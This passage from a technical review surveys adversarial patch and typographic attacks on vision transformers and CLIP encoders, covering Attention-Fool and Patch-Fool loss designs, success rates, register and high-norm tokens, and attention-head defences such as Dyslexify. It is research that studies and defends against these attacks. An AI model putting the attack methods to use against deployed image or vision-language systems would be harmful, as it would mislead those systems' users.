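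Fu and colleagues also rewarded the attack for increasing the patch's attention weights. Adding this reward to the classification loss made the attack much weaker, raising DeiT-B's accuracy from 22.1% to 63.5%. Increasing attention and causing misclassification often required conflicting changes to the pixels. When the researchers removed the part of the attention gradient that worked against misclassification, accuracy fell to 19.0%, lower than without the attention reward.

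### Why ordinary attacks underuse attention

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, explained why a standard attack may miss much of what a patch can do. They split the gradient of an attention head into two parts:

$$\nabla_X\,\text{SelfAH}_h(X) = \left[(\nabla_X A_h(X))\,X + A_h(X)\,1_X\right]W_V^h$$

Here $X$ contains the tokens, $A_h$ is the head's table of attention weights, and $1_X$ is a matrix of ones. The first part covers changes to the attention weights, and the second covers changes to the values. On a natural image, the first part was typically about 20 times smaller than the second in the first six layers of the ViTs and DeiTs, but the difference narrowed in later layers. Over 100 images, the median ratio of the first part to the second in the last layer averaged 0.25 for ViT-B and 0.10 for DeiT-B.

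An attack that follows this gradient mostly changes the content the patch passes on and treats the attention weights as nearly constant, because the softmax has a shallow slope when attention weights are very low or very high.

Lovisotto and colleagues built a toy model to find out when one token can draw nearly all of the attention. Every component of every token is a random number with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. The key matrix multiplies a token by $w$ and the query matrix multiplies it by $-w$. The attacker may change each component of one token by at most $\varepsilon$, and succeeds if that token receives an attention weight of at least 0.99 from at least 95% of the queries.

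The required $\varepsilon$ fell under three conditions: larger projection weights $w$, more dimensions $d_k$, and a mean $\mu$ further from zero. A short calculation shows why. If the attacker lowers every component of the chosen token by $\varepsilon$, the logit that token $j$ gives it rises by

$$\frac{w^2\varepsilon\sum_k x_{jk}}{\sqrt{d_k}} \approx w^2\varepsilon\,\mu\sqrt{d_k}.$$

With 64 dimensions and $\mu = 1$, the token's score rises by $8w^2\varepsilon$ on average, with a standard deviation of only $w^2\varepsilon$ across queries, so the score rises for practically every query. With $\mu = 0$, the average change is zero, and the same edit raises the score for about half the queries and lowers it for the rest.

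A mean $\mu$ far from zero separates the queries and keys into two clusters. Moving a single key towards the query cluster then brings it closer to all the queries at once.

Trained transformers seem to meet the three conditions. Their queries and keys have many dimensions, and the learned shift in layer normalisation usually moves the inputs off centre. To measure the size of the weights, Lovisotto and colleagues computed the largest singular value of the combined query and key matrices, which is the most the combination can stretch a vector. It was about 0.8 in the first layer of a randomly initialised base-size model, 61 in a trained ViT-B and 175 in a trained DeiT-B. By the sixth layer it had fallen to 4.8 in ViT-B and 29 in DeiT-B, still well above the 1.2 in the randomly initialised model. These values don't predict which trained model is more vulnerable, since DeiT-B had the larger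 value in all six layers but withstood the attacks better than ViT-B.

Their attack, Attention-Fool, avoids the flat softmax by working on the logits. For a patch at position $i^*$, it increases the average logit over all $n$ queries,

$$\mathcal{L}_{kq}^{hl} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j B^{hl}_{ji^*},$$

where $B^{hl}$ contains the logits in head $h$ of layer $l$. The gradient of a logit with respect to the key depends on the query and not on the current attention weight, so it stays useful even when the patch gets almost no attention. A smooth maximum combines the heads and layers, which lets the optimisation concentrate on those that are easiest to influence. A second version counts only the class token's query. The attack adds either term to the ordinary classification loss.

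The scale of the logits was crucial. Lovisotto and colleagues rescaled the queries and keys so that their average length in every head was 1. Without this step, ViT-B kept 79.8% to 81.7% accuracy under the combined losses they tried, far more than under the ordinary loss alone.

### Results for one patch in a corner

Lovisotto and colleagues placed a 16×16 pixel square in the top left corner of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, covering exactly one input patch. They ran 250 optimisation steps with and without momentum, which averages the gradient over recent steps. In the table, "attention loss" means that the version of this loss aimed at the class token was added to the ordinary loss.

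| Model | Accuracy without attack (%) | Ordinary loss (%) | Ordinary loss with momentum (%) | Attention loss with momentum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 80.6 | 55.1 | 49.0 | n/a |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 13.5 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B-384 | 86.4 | 31.2 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-T | 69.4 | 19.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 36.0 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B-384 | 82.0 | 58.8 | 41.7 | 40.6 |

The models marked 384 process images of 384×384 pixels, of which the square covers only 0.17%. ViT-B-384 still misclassified nearly everything.

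The ordinary loss causes most of the drop in accuracy. With momentum, it brings ViT-B down to 3.1% on its own, and adding the attention loss removes only the last three points. Without momentum, adding the attention loss lowers accuracy from 13.5% to 2.6%. The attention loss therefore makes a successful patch easier to find, but a well-tuned attack using the ordinary loss can often find one too. Any robust accuracy in the table is an upper limit, since a better attack could lower it.

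This comparison with ResNet50 is less controlled than the matched pairs of Gu and colleagues. ViT-B and DeiT-B have the same architecture, yet the same attack left them with 0.1% and 13.1% accuracy, so training makes a big difference. Training also mattered when Fu and colleagues trained networks on images with faint adversarial changes. Accuracy under a one-patch attack rose from 4.0% to 22.5% for DeiT-Ti and from 12.7% to 23.5% for ResNet-18, which almost closed the gap between them, though both lost accuracy on ordinary images.

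The best layer to attack also varied, and Lovisotto and colleagues found no pattern that held across models. Aiming the attention loss at the first layer alone reduced ViT-B's accuracy to 0.0%, while aiming it at the second left accuracy at 39.1%, much higher than under the ordinary loss with momentum. For DeiT-B, the eighth layer worked best and the second worst. Shrinking the square to 8×8 pixels, a quarter of an input patch, raised ViT-B's accuracy to 50.1% and DeiT-B's to 65.3%.

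They also reported that the loss from *Patch-Fool*, which acts on attention weights after the softmax, was weaker than their own. It left ViT-B with 17.5% accuracy and DeiT-B with 52.9%. They tested only the loss, without Patch-Fool's patch selection and with a different optimiser. Fu and colleagues reduced DeiT-B to 19.0% with their complete attack. Patch selection accounted for less than three points of accuracy in their tests, so the optimiser or the fixed corner position may explain more of the difference. The result doesn't establish that one complete attack is stronger than the other.

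Making a classifier predict a chosen class is harder than causing any error. When Lovisotto and colleagues picked one target class, the best patches produced it for 43.6% of images on ViT-B, 77.1% on DeiT-B and 38.9% on ResNet50. The attention loss gave no consistent benefit. Gu and colleagues, who picked a random target for each image, succeeded 24.9% of the time on DeiT-small, compared with 61.5% when any wrong answer counted. A large shift in the representation is therefore easier to achieve than a specific one, even when the target is just one of 1,000 fixed labels.

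### Effects on distant objects

A classifier gives one answer for the whole image, so a wrong answer could reflect only the patch's own strong content. An object detector is a better test of whether a patch affects distant parts of the image because it has to find separate objects in separate places. Lovisotto and colleagues attacked DETR, a detector in which a CNN computes a grid of features and a transformer then processes them as tokens.

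They put a patch of up to 64×64 pixels, less than 0.64% of the image, near the top left corner of 100 photographs and optimised it to make the detector miss objects. To exclude local effects, they ignored any object or detection with more than half of its box under the patch. They scored the detector by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the detector finds the right objects in the right places.

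For DETR with a 101-layer CNN, mAP fell from 54.4 to 2.1, so the detector missed most objects, including those far from the patch. The ordinary loss alone reduced mAP only to 31.8. A patch optimised only to draw attention in the first transformer layer, without reference to the detector's output, also reduced it to 2.1. The version with a 50-layer CNN was less vulnerable, with the combined loss reducing its mAP from 53.0 to 21.0.

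Lovisotto and colleagues then reran the attacked images, replacing the targeted token with the one computed from the clean image and leaving the rest of the attacked feature grid as it was. For patches made with the combined loss, this raised mAP from 2.1 to 48.9 in the 101-layer detector. In a version with a finer feature grid, mAP rose from 4.2 to 56.6, almost the clean score of 56.7. For patches made with the ordinary loss, the same replacement changed little, presumably because the CNN had spread their effect over several tokens.

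The swap is direct evidence that one token among at least 625 can suppress detections across the image. Because it restores the whole token, it doesn't separate the effect of the token's key from that of its value. The attention-only patch also succeeded, which suggests that the key was essential, although the queries would still have received the token's value once they attended to it.

### Position, alignment and transfer

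The position of an optimised patch matters less for ViTs than for CNNs. Gu and colleagues optimised patches at every location and found that they fooled DeiT at similar rates across the image, even when the object was exactly in the centre. ResNets were most vulnerable to patches in the centre, even when the object was in a corner. Lovisotto and colleagues found a similar pattern when they moved their square patch to the centre. ResNet50's accuracy dropped from 49.0% to 31.1%, while ViT-B's stayed near zero and DeiT-B's went from 13.1% to 11.7%. Testing only corner patches therefore makes CNNs look more robust than they are.

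Position may matter more for other kinds of patch. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) used a neural network to generate patches of 32×32 and 64×64 pixels, both larger than one input patch, and tested them on traffic signs. The patches worked best in regions that Grad-CAM, a method for finding the areas that most influence a prediction, had marked as important, and were generally less effective when placed at random.

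Moving a finished patch usually makes it much less effective. Gu and colleagues found that a shift of one pixel reduced the fooling rate on DeiT-small from 61.5% to about 0.3%. The shifted pattern spills into the next patch, and it also produces a different token because the patch projection gives each pixel position its own weights. A shift of 16 pixels, which lines the pattern up with the neighbouring patch, left the rate at about 8% on DeiT-small and 29% on DeiT-tiny. Fu and colleagues found that patches made for the centre had some effect on neighbouring positions and little on distant ones.

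Despite this fragility, a misaligned square can still fool a ViT as long as the attacker knows its final position in advance. Gu and colleagues fooled DeiT-small 47.9% of the time with a square optimised at a random position, where it could overlap several input patches.

Patches also transferred poorly to other images and models. On other images, a 16×16 patch made for one image fooled DeiT-small 2.1% of the time and DeiT-tiny 6.4% of the time. Patches made on one model fooled another at most 2.2% of the time. The very high success rates therefore apply to an attacker who has the model, the exact image and control over the pixels after any resizing.

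Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, dropped two of these requirements with an attack called G-Patch. Shao trained a small network to generate a single patch that would make a classifier predict a chosen class on many images, wherever it was placed, but the patch had to be larger.

| Patch size | Share of image | Whole input patches always covered | Success on ViT-B/16 (%) |
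|---|---|---|---|
| 48×48 | 4.6% | 4 | 6.7 |
| 64×64 | 8.2% | 9 | 69.6 |
| 80×80 | 12.8% | 16 | 97.1 |

An 80×80 square covers at least 16 complete input patches wherever the attacker puts it, so this experiment no longer tests what one patch can do. It does show that an attacker who can use a larger area doesn't need exact alignment. Shao also printed patches, photographed them beside objects and reported that they still worked, but gave examples instead of a success rate.

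Swin did worse than the ordinary ViTs in Shao's tests. Attacks with a 48×48 patch succeeded 59.5% of the time on Swin, compared with 6.7% on ViT-B/16. Gu and colleagues, however, had found Swin as robust as CNNs against a single small patch. Swin's local attention windows limit how far a small patch's influence can spread, but a large patch may fill entire windows and leave no clean tokens in them to attend to. This explanation is a guess, because the two attacks differ in many other ways.

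### Newer encoders

No one seems to have published a repeat of the 16×16 test on CLIP, SigLIP or DINO, the encoder families most relevant to vision-language models. These encoders use the same kind of attention as the classifiers above, so the mechanism should carry over, but the success rates may differ because robustness varied so much between ViT-B and DeiT-B.

The closest test is by Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*. They attacked CLIP ViT-B/16 and a variant, DiffCLIP, with adversarial patches and with small changes to the whole image. DiffCLIP uses differential attention, which computes two tables of attention weights and subtracts part of the second from the first to cancel irrelevant content:

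$$(A_1 - \lambda A_2)V$$

If an edit moves the two tables in opposite directions, subtracting one from the other adds the changes. When both are equally sensitive and $\lambda$ is 0.8, the usual starting value, the result can be 1.8 times as sensitive as the first table alone. The attacks generally succeeded at least as often on DiffCLIP as on CLIP, and the difference was smallest on ImageNet. The form of attention therefore affects how well a CLIP-type encoder withstands attacks, but the experiment compared two transformers, so it doesn't show how CLIP ranks against a CNN.

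*Beyond Classification* (2025) reports the same contrast between natural and adversarial damage that Gu and colleagues found, this time in DINOv2, a ViT that learns from images without labels. The encoder still performed well under blur, JPEG compression and loss of colour, but a basic gradient attack ruined its performance. That attack changed the whole image rather than one patch.

*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) combined natural noise with adversarial patches that earlier work had optimised against three CNNs. ResNet-50 kept 60.9% accuracy with a patch alone and 12.5% when impulse noise was added, whereas models with global attention stayed comparatively accurate. This result is compatible with the high success rates of white-box attacks on ViTs. A patch optimised against a CNN need not match a transformer's queries, so it may have little effect on a ViT, much like natural corruption.

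## Measurements of how local information reaches the global representation

Saha, Konkle and Alvarez (2025), in *Leveraging Vision Transformers to Propose a Context-Dependent Computational Mechanism*, traced how a change to one patch moves through a network, using ordinary pictures of faces. An attack can show that one patch overturns a classifier's answer, but not the route the change took. The study's model, a ViT-B/32 trained to recognise people, divides a 224×224 image into only 49 patches. For nine people, they used an image generator to widen the nose in five steps, keeping the edit inside one patch.

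As controls, they added noise to the nose or scrambled its pixels. They tuned both so that, before the first attention layer, the patch's token moved as far as it did when they widened the nose. Any later difference therefore comes from the kind of change, not its size.

Saha and colleagues measured the network's confidence in the original identity at each step and summarized the results as an area under a curve. They don't define this area precisely, but their description fits only if a smaller area means a greater loss of confidence. The area was 1.60 for widened noses, 3.44 for noise and 3.39 for scrambled pixels. By the third step, the network misidentified nearly all the widened-nose images.

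They then replayed the activations from each edited image, but restored the nose patch's original token at every stage. The edit could now reach the class token only through the traces it had left in the other patches. The area for widened noses rose only slightly, to 1.81. If noise did not make the network more confident, an unedited face would score at least 3.47, so these traces alone reproduce at least roughly nine-tenths of the loss.

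This is the clearest evidence that a local change can alter the global representation mainly by changing the tokens of unedited patches. However, it comes from one network and one facial feature, and training for face recognition rewards sensitivity to small differences between faces. Saha and colleagues report results for the network as a whole, so it's unclear at which layer information about the new nose reached the tokens for the eyes and mouth.

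### Growth and decay through the layers

Two studies give figures by layer, although neither changed only one patch. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) swapped the one direction in a ViT's token vectors that encodes distance from the camera. After a swap in layer 1, 12% of the effect on the predicted distance remained one layer later, and 0.6% remained at layer 12. After a swap in layer 8, 76% remained one layer later and 18% at layer 12. Later layers partly overwrite the swapped direction and recompute the distance from the rest of the vector.

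Unlike the effect of swapping one direction, the effect of an attack grows in later layers. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) compared tokens from clean and attacked images by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the first three layers, 80% to 100% of the similarities were above 0.8, and the difference grew after that. The two results are compatible because later layers can restore a swapped direction from the plentiful evidence elsewhere, while attacks are optimised to produce changes that later layers will enlarge.

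### Splitting CLIP's output by patch and head

It would be convenient to read a patch's influence straight off the final vector. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, came close to this. Because of the residual connections, the class token's final vector is a sum of the updates from all the blocks. Leaving aside layer normalisation, which they handle separately, CLIP's output for an image $I$ is

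$$M(I) = P z^0_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{l,h,i} c_{i,l,h} + \sum_l P\,\text{MLP}^l_{\text{cls}}, \qquad c_{i,l,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}.$$

Here $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the attention weight from the class token to token $i$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, and $W_{VO}$ combines the value and output matrices. The matrix $P$ projects the result into CLIP's shared space for images and captions, so each term $c_{i,l,h}$ is a vector that can be compared with a caption.

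To find out which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced some of them with their averages over many images. Replacing the terms from all the feed-forward networks lowered ViT-L's accuracy on ImageNet only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Replacing those from all attention layers except the last four also made little difference, but replacing those from the last four as well ruined performance. Many of the late heads specialise, for example in colours, counting or places. On bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, removing the direct contributions of the place heads raised ViT-L's accuracy on the worst group from 47.7% to 72.9%.

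Adding up the terms for each patch gives a map of which parts of the image support a given caption. These maps separated objects from backgrounds with 75.2% pixel accuracy, compared with 70.3% for Grad-CAM. So the patch tokens that the class token attends to in CLIP's last layers still contain a good deal of information about their own location.

But the decomposition covers only direct effects, as Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge. The token $z_i^{l-1}$ has already been through $l-1$ rounds of mixing. If a new nose alters the token for an eye, and the class token attends to the eye, the resulting change is attributed to the eye. For the same reason, the small direct effect of the early layers doesn't show that they are unimportant. The averaging replaced only what those layers add directly to the output, and the later layers still received their original results. Saha and colleagues'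 replay suggests that for some edits, most of the effect is indirect.

According to *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024), the formula also doesn't apply directly to encoders that modify the plain ViT, such as those with window attention.

### Patch tokens that stop describing their patch

In some encoders, the mixing goes so far that a few patch tokens hardly describe their own patch. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found these tokens when an object-finding method that worked well with DINO did badly with its successor, DINOv2. DINOv2's attention maps had bright spots in empty background areas. The tokens at these spots had a norm (vector length) about ten times that of the others. In the largest DINOv2 model, most tokens had a norm below 100, while 2.37% were above 150. These high-norm tokens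 became distinct around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training.

They tend to sit on patches that look much like their neighbours. To find out what information these tokens hold, Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers, or probes, on single tokens. The last three rows show how accurately the probes identified the whole image's subject from one token.

| Probe | Ordinary patch token | High-norm token | Class token |
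|---|---|---|---|
| Patch position, accuracy (%) | 41.7 | 22.8 | n/a |
| Patch pixels, reconstruction error | 18.4 | 25.2 | n/a |
| ImageNet class (%) | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| Aircraft model (%) | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Car model (%) | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |

A high-norm token over blank sky therefore holds little information about that patch of sky but much about the aircraft elsewhere in the picture. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network learns to recognise redundant patches and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

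Background tokens can carry information about the object in smaller networks too. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) found that, in a ViT-B/16, the patches whose features most closely matched the class token were mostly background. Masking up to 70% of the input patches, starting with the closest matches, did not reduce accuracy. Since their pixels were not needed for accuracy, the relevant information in their tokens had presumably come from the object.

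Registers are extra learned tokens that give the network somewhere else to store this information. They start out the same for every image and take part in attention like other tokens, but the encoder discards them at the end. Darcet and colleagues retrained three kinds of encoder with four registers each, and the high-norm patch tokens disappeared. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed about the same. On one standard test, object finding improved from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2 but got slightly worse with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

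### The neurons that create them

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues looked for the cause of the high norms in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 (*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, 2025). The high norms appeared after the feed-forward network of layer 6, and the class token's attention to those patches jumped immediately after. Fewer than ten feed-forward neurons were consistently very active at these positions and appeared to produce the high norms.

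Jiang and colleagues copied these neurons' highest activation to another position and set their activations to zero everywhere else. This let them move the high norms to any patch they chose, and the class token's attention moved too. When they moved the high norms to an added blank token, it worked much like a trained register. Switching the neurons off without providing a new position lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by about 20%, so the network needs high-norm tokens.

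Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment in a LLaVA model, where the high-norm tokens from the CLIP encoder drew the language model's attention when it produced an answer. They moved the high norms to an extra token that the language model never received, and the average score over eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. The language model therefore doesn't seem to need the high-norm tokens themselves, although the patch tokens it received could still have taken information from the extra token inside the encoder.

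### Which encoders have them

Darcet and colleagues saw high-norm tokens only in the three largest sizes of DINOv2, but size does not reliably predict them in other encoders. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues confirmed the main results for the largest DINOv2 and also found high-norm tokens in small versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT3. They found none in DINO or in the small and base versions of DINOv2. Their probes treated the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each encoder as high-norm, even where no token stood out.

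| Encoder | Ordinary token, ImageNet accuracy (%) | Longest 2% of tokens (%) | Class token or pooled vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-giant | 50.0 | 68.3 | 81.6 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 59.2 | 69.5 | 75.8 |
| DeiT3-M | 69.2 | 79.0 | 81.1 |
| DINOv2-small | 55.6 | 57.0 | 74.8 |
| Swin-S | 74.1 | 76.2 | 82.0 |
| PVT-b2 | 69.3 | 63.5 | 80.9 |

In the first three encoders, the longest tokens hold clearly more global information than ordinary ones. Swin and PVT, which process the image at several resolutions, distribute information differently across tokens. In PVT, the longest tokens were worse than ordinary ones for identifying the image but perfect for identifying their own position.

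Baxevanakis and colleagues also point out that a token can attract a lot of attention without having a high norm, as some did in DINOv2-large. An attention map is therefore not enough to identify the tokens that store global information.

### What the class token reads

If a few tokens collect information about the whole image, the class token may have little reason to read the patches. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested this in the four sizes of DINOv2 with registers. They split the class token's output in the last attention layer into two sums:

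$$o_{\text{cls}} = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i + \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j.$$

In the small and base models, most of the attention went to patches. In the large and giant models, more of it went to registers, though in the giant model this varied a lot between images.

Attention weights alone can be misleading, because a token with a large weight may have a short value vector. Lappe and Giese therefore blocked one group of tokens at a time and compared the result with the full output. They used centred kernel alignment, which is high when the same images are similar to each other in both sets of vectors. For the two smaller models, the patches alone reproduced the full output almost perfectly. For the giant model, the patches alone matched it less well, and the registers alone came closer. For one example image, the patch part and the full output had a cosine similarity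 of −0.009, so they were nearly perpendicular.

Removing the registers doesn't restore the connection between the patches and the class token. In the giant DINOv2 without registers, the class token's final content came more from its own earlier content, carried forward by the residual connection, than from what the last layer added from the patches. The class token was already close to its final state by the second-to-last layer.

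High-norm tokens look nearly identical from one image to the next, which had raised some doubt about whether they carry information about the image. For the register with the largest norm in the giant model, Lappe and Giese found an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images. But a few very large components cause almost all of this similarity. Layer normalisation scales them down before attention, and the query, key and value matrices can filter them out, so other components can still carry information about the image.

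All these measurements concern the last layer. The registers start out identical for every image, so any information they contain about a particular image came from its patches in earlier layers.

### A two-step route for a changed patch

These findings suggest that in a large encoder, a changed patch may affect the summary mainly through a few registers or high-norm tokens. These tokens would pick up the change in the early or middle layers, and the class token would later get it from them.

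Some made-up weights show how much this could matter. Suppose the class token gives 80% of its attention to four registers and spreads the rest evenly over 256 patches. It reads each patch directly with a weight of 0.0008. If the registers had earlier attended equally to all 261 tokens, each gave the edited patch a weight of 0.0038. The route through the registers then passes on 0.8 × 0.0038, or about 0.003, of the change in the patch's value, four times the direct share. If the edited patch had captured 43% of each register's attention, the figure would be 0.34. (This assumes that the value matrices preserve the length of the change.)

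Such a route could make an attack easier, since the patch's key would have to match the queries of only a few tokens instead of hundreds. But it could also limit the attack's effect. Once a token's vector is ten times as long as the others, layer normalisation shrinks the effect of any further update to about a tenth, so the change would have to arrive early or be large.

*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the second step. The study replaced registers in DINOv2-small with their average values. Replacing one of the four registers had little effect, but replacing two reduced the similarity to the original representation to about 0.5, so changing a few tokens can disturb the rest of the encoder.

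Their main comparison is less convincing. Disrupting the most active features in registers lowered similarity by 48.17%, against 0.31% for high-norm patch tokens. But disrupting the least active register features lowered it by almost as much, 47.05%. DINOv2-small also has no real high-norm tokens, according to Baxevanakis and colleagues, so the 0.31% figure is for ordinary patch tokens with the largest norms.

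Nobody seems to have traced an adversarial patch's effect through registers or high-norm tokens. Lovisotto and colleagues swapped a single token in the detector DETR, but this didn't show which other tokens passed on the patch's effect.

Jiang and colleagues ran the closest test under attack, using about 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading words written on them. The words fooled CLIP 50.5% of the time. When the researchers moved the high norms onto the patches containing the words, the rate dropped to 7.5%, about the same as when the words were painted over. A patch whose token becomes high-norm evidently passes on little of its own content. The test doesn't show whether high-norm tokens elsewhere normally help to spread the words' influence. The researchers also edited neurons directly, and it is still unknown whether the pixels of one patch could trigger the same neurons.

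Registers alone don't protect an encoder against changes to the whole image. In *Robustness Tokens*, Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025) attacked DINOv2 by changing every patch, rather than just one, by at most 8 brightness steps per pixel. The cosine similarity between clean and attacked features fell to 0.05–0.12 without registers and 0.01–0.08 with them. Pulfer and colleagues suspect that attacks exploit the unusually large activations in big models.

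### How much long-range attention ordinary images need

However, an encoder may not need all its long-range connections to process a normal photograph. A 2026 workshop paper, *Probing Information Flow in Vision Transformers Through Controlled Attention Perturbation*, removed 75% of the attention connections in networks for three tasks. Performance fell by 2% for CLIP's matching of images and captions and by 7% for classification. Image generation by diffusion got 274% worse, perhaps because errors build up over its 250 steps. Keeping only connections between nearby patches preserved performance 7.6 times better than keeping random ones.

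Much of the long-range attention is unnecessary for recognising ordinary images, and a typical patch probably has little effect on the distant patches that the summary depends on. This fits the finding that natural corruption of a few patches rarely changes a classifier's answer.

This is weaker evidence about an optimised patch, because a sparse network can still spread a change widely. On a 14×14 grid, keeping a quarter of the connections leaves each patch linked to about 49 others. If the links are random, two layers connect nearly every pair of patches. If they form a 7×7 window around each patch, a change needs five of ViT-Base's twelve layers to cross from one corner to the opposite one.

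## Written words in an image and the attention heads that carry them

A word on a sticky note can change how CLIP classifies a whole photograph. Researchers have traced much of this effect to a small share of the encoder's attention heads. Switching off what those heads send to the class token restores most of the lost accuracy. Unlike attention maps alone, this result provides causal evidence of a path from one image region to the global representation.

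Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) described these typographic attacks in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. In one example, the word "iPod" appeared eight times across a photograph of a meerkat, and CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. According to the technology news site The Decoder, this version of CLIP was based on a ResNet, so the weakness isn't specific to ViTs. It probably comes from training on captioned images, where words in the picture often match the caption. In a ViT, though, researchers can switch off attention heads one at a time.

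### Where the word enters the class token

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, studied five OpenCLIP encoders, from ViT-B with 144 heads to ViT-bigG with 576. They took photos from 100 ImageNet classes and wrote the name of a wrong class at a random place on each photo. They then trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer, one to identify the object and one to identify the written word.

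The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did poorly in the early layers, improved sharply in the second half of the network, and was more than 99% accurate at the last layer of all five encoders.

Attention blocks raised the accuracy of both probes, while feed-forward networks tended to lower it. The rise is expected, since only attention can bring in information from the patches. To explain the more surprising drop, Hufe and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward networks compress or discard information. In ViT-B, they counted how many independent directions accounted for 95% of the variation in the class token. The count mostly rose after attention and fell after feed-forward networks, though some of the last layers did the opposite. The drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the information is gone, because a linear probe can also fail when the network has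 re-encoded the information in a form the probe can't use.

### Choosing the heads and switching them off

To find the heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues added words to the bottom two rows of the patch grid in 10,000 photographs. For each head, they calculated how much of the class token's attention to patches went to the patches with words, and added this share up over all images $x$:

$$T = \sum_x \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_{\text{cls},t}(x)}{\sum_{t \in \text{patches}} A_{\text{cls},t}(x)}$$

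Most heads in ViT-B did not attend preferentially to the words. A few scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all of them in the second half of the network. The word probe's accuracy began to rise sharply only after the layers containing these heads.

A head can attend to a word without passing on information about it, so the researchers also tested what each head does. They went down the ranking, switched off one more head at a time, and kept it off if accuracy on attacked images improved. They stopped when accuracy on clean images had fallen by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row had brought no improvement. They switched a head off by setting only its contribution to the class token to zero. The patch tokens still received that head's output, so information about the word could still spread among them.

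For comparison, the researchers used a text detector to find the words, then blurred them. The table gives the results on the 100 ImageNet classes.

| Encoder | Heads switched off | Attacked, original encoder (%) | Attacked, heads off (%) | Attacked, words blurred (%) | Clean, original encoder (%) | Clean, heads off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
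| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 79.8 | 79.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 83.2 | 82.6 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 85.1 | 84.7 |

Blurring roughly shows how much accuracy an encoder can regain once the words are unreadable. In ViT-B, switching off eight heads recovers 92% as much accuracy as blurring does, so nearly all of the recoverable accuracy loss comes through what those heads send to the class token. In ViT-G the figure is 67%, so about a third of the recoverable loss comes through other heads or less direct routes.

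The method also raised accuracy by 9 to 31 percentage points on three collections of photographs with handwritten notes. On clean photographs of food and aircraft, it lowered accuracy by at most 1.7 points.

Hufe and colleagues also tested the heads without switching them off. They fixed the class token's attention to itself at a value $\alpha$ and rescaled its attention to the patches to sum to $1 - \alpha$. The higher $\alpha$ was, the less effective the attack was. Some of these heads seem to shift their attention in a similar way without intervention. The highest-scoring head in ViT-B attends more to the patches, and less to the class token, when an image contains words. Some ordinary ImageNet photographs had the same effect, and many of them contained watermarks or copyright tags. Words therefore seem to act partly through the key route, by drawing more attention to their patches.

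The treated encoders lost 8 to 30 points of accuracy on a test of recognising cropped words. That loss may be acceptable where reading isn't needed. In a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions, misleading words reduced accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the selected heads raised it to 81.4%.

### Finding the heads without labels

Dyslexify needs labelled images to check whether each head should stay off. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) developed two scores that don't use class labels. Both rely on a sparse dictionary, a small network that describes each head's output as a combination of a few features from a large set. The team trained dictionaries for the last 20% of layers in five CLIP encoders.

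The first score, clarity, is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of the images that activate a feature most strongly. Clarity is high for a feature that responds to Siamese cats, because the images resemble one another, and low for one that responds to text, because book covers, product labels and watermarks have little in common besides text. The researchers selected heads whose average clarity was more than one standard deviation below the mean for their layer.

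The second score measures how much extra attention to each patch would strengthen a feature. It applies the key-route formula to one feature at a time. The score is the class token's attention weight on the patch, multiplied by how much more strongly the patch's value matches the feature than the attention-weighted average value does. The researchers added words along one edge of unlabelled images and selected heads whose positive scores were concentrated on the patches with words.

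Setting $\alpha$ to 1 in the selected heads makes the class token attend only to itself. The table shows average accuracy over the five encoders. RTA-100, Disentangling and PAINT are mostly photographs of objects with misleading notes. For the last collection, an image-editing model added words in forms such as neon signs, billboards and watermarks.

| Method | Clean ImageNet (%) | RTA-100 (%) | Disentangling (%) | PAINT (%) | Edited ImageNet (%) |
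|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
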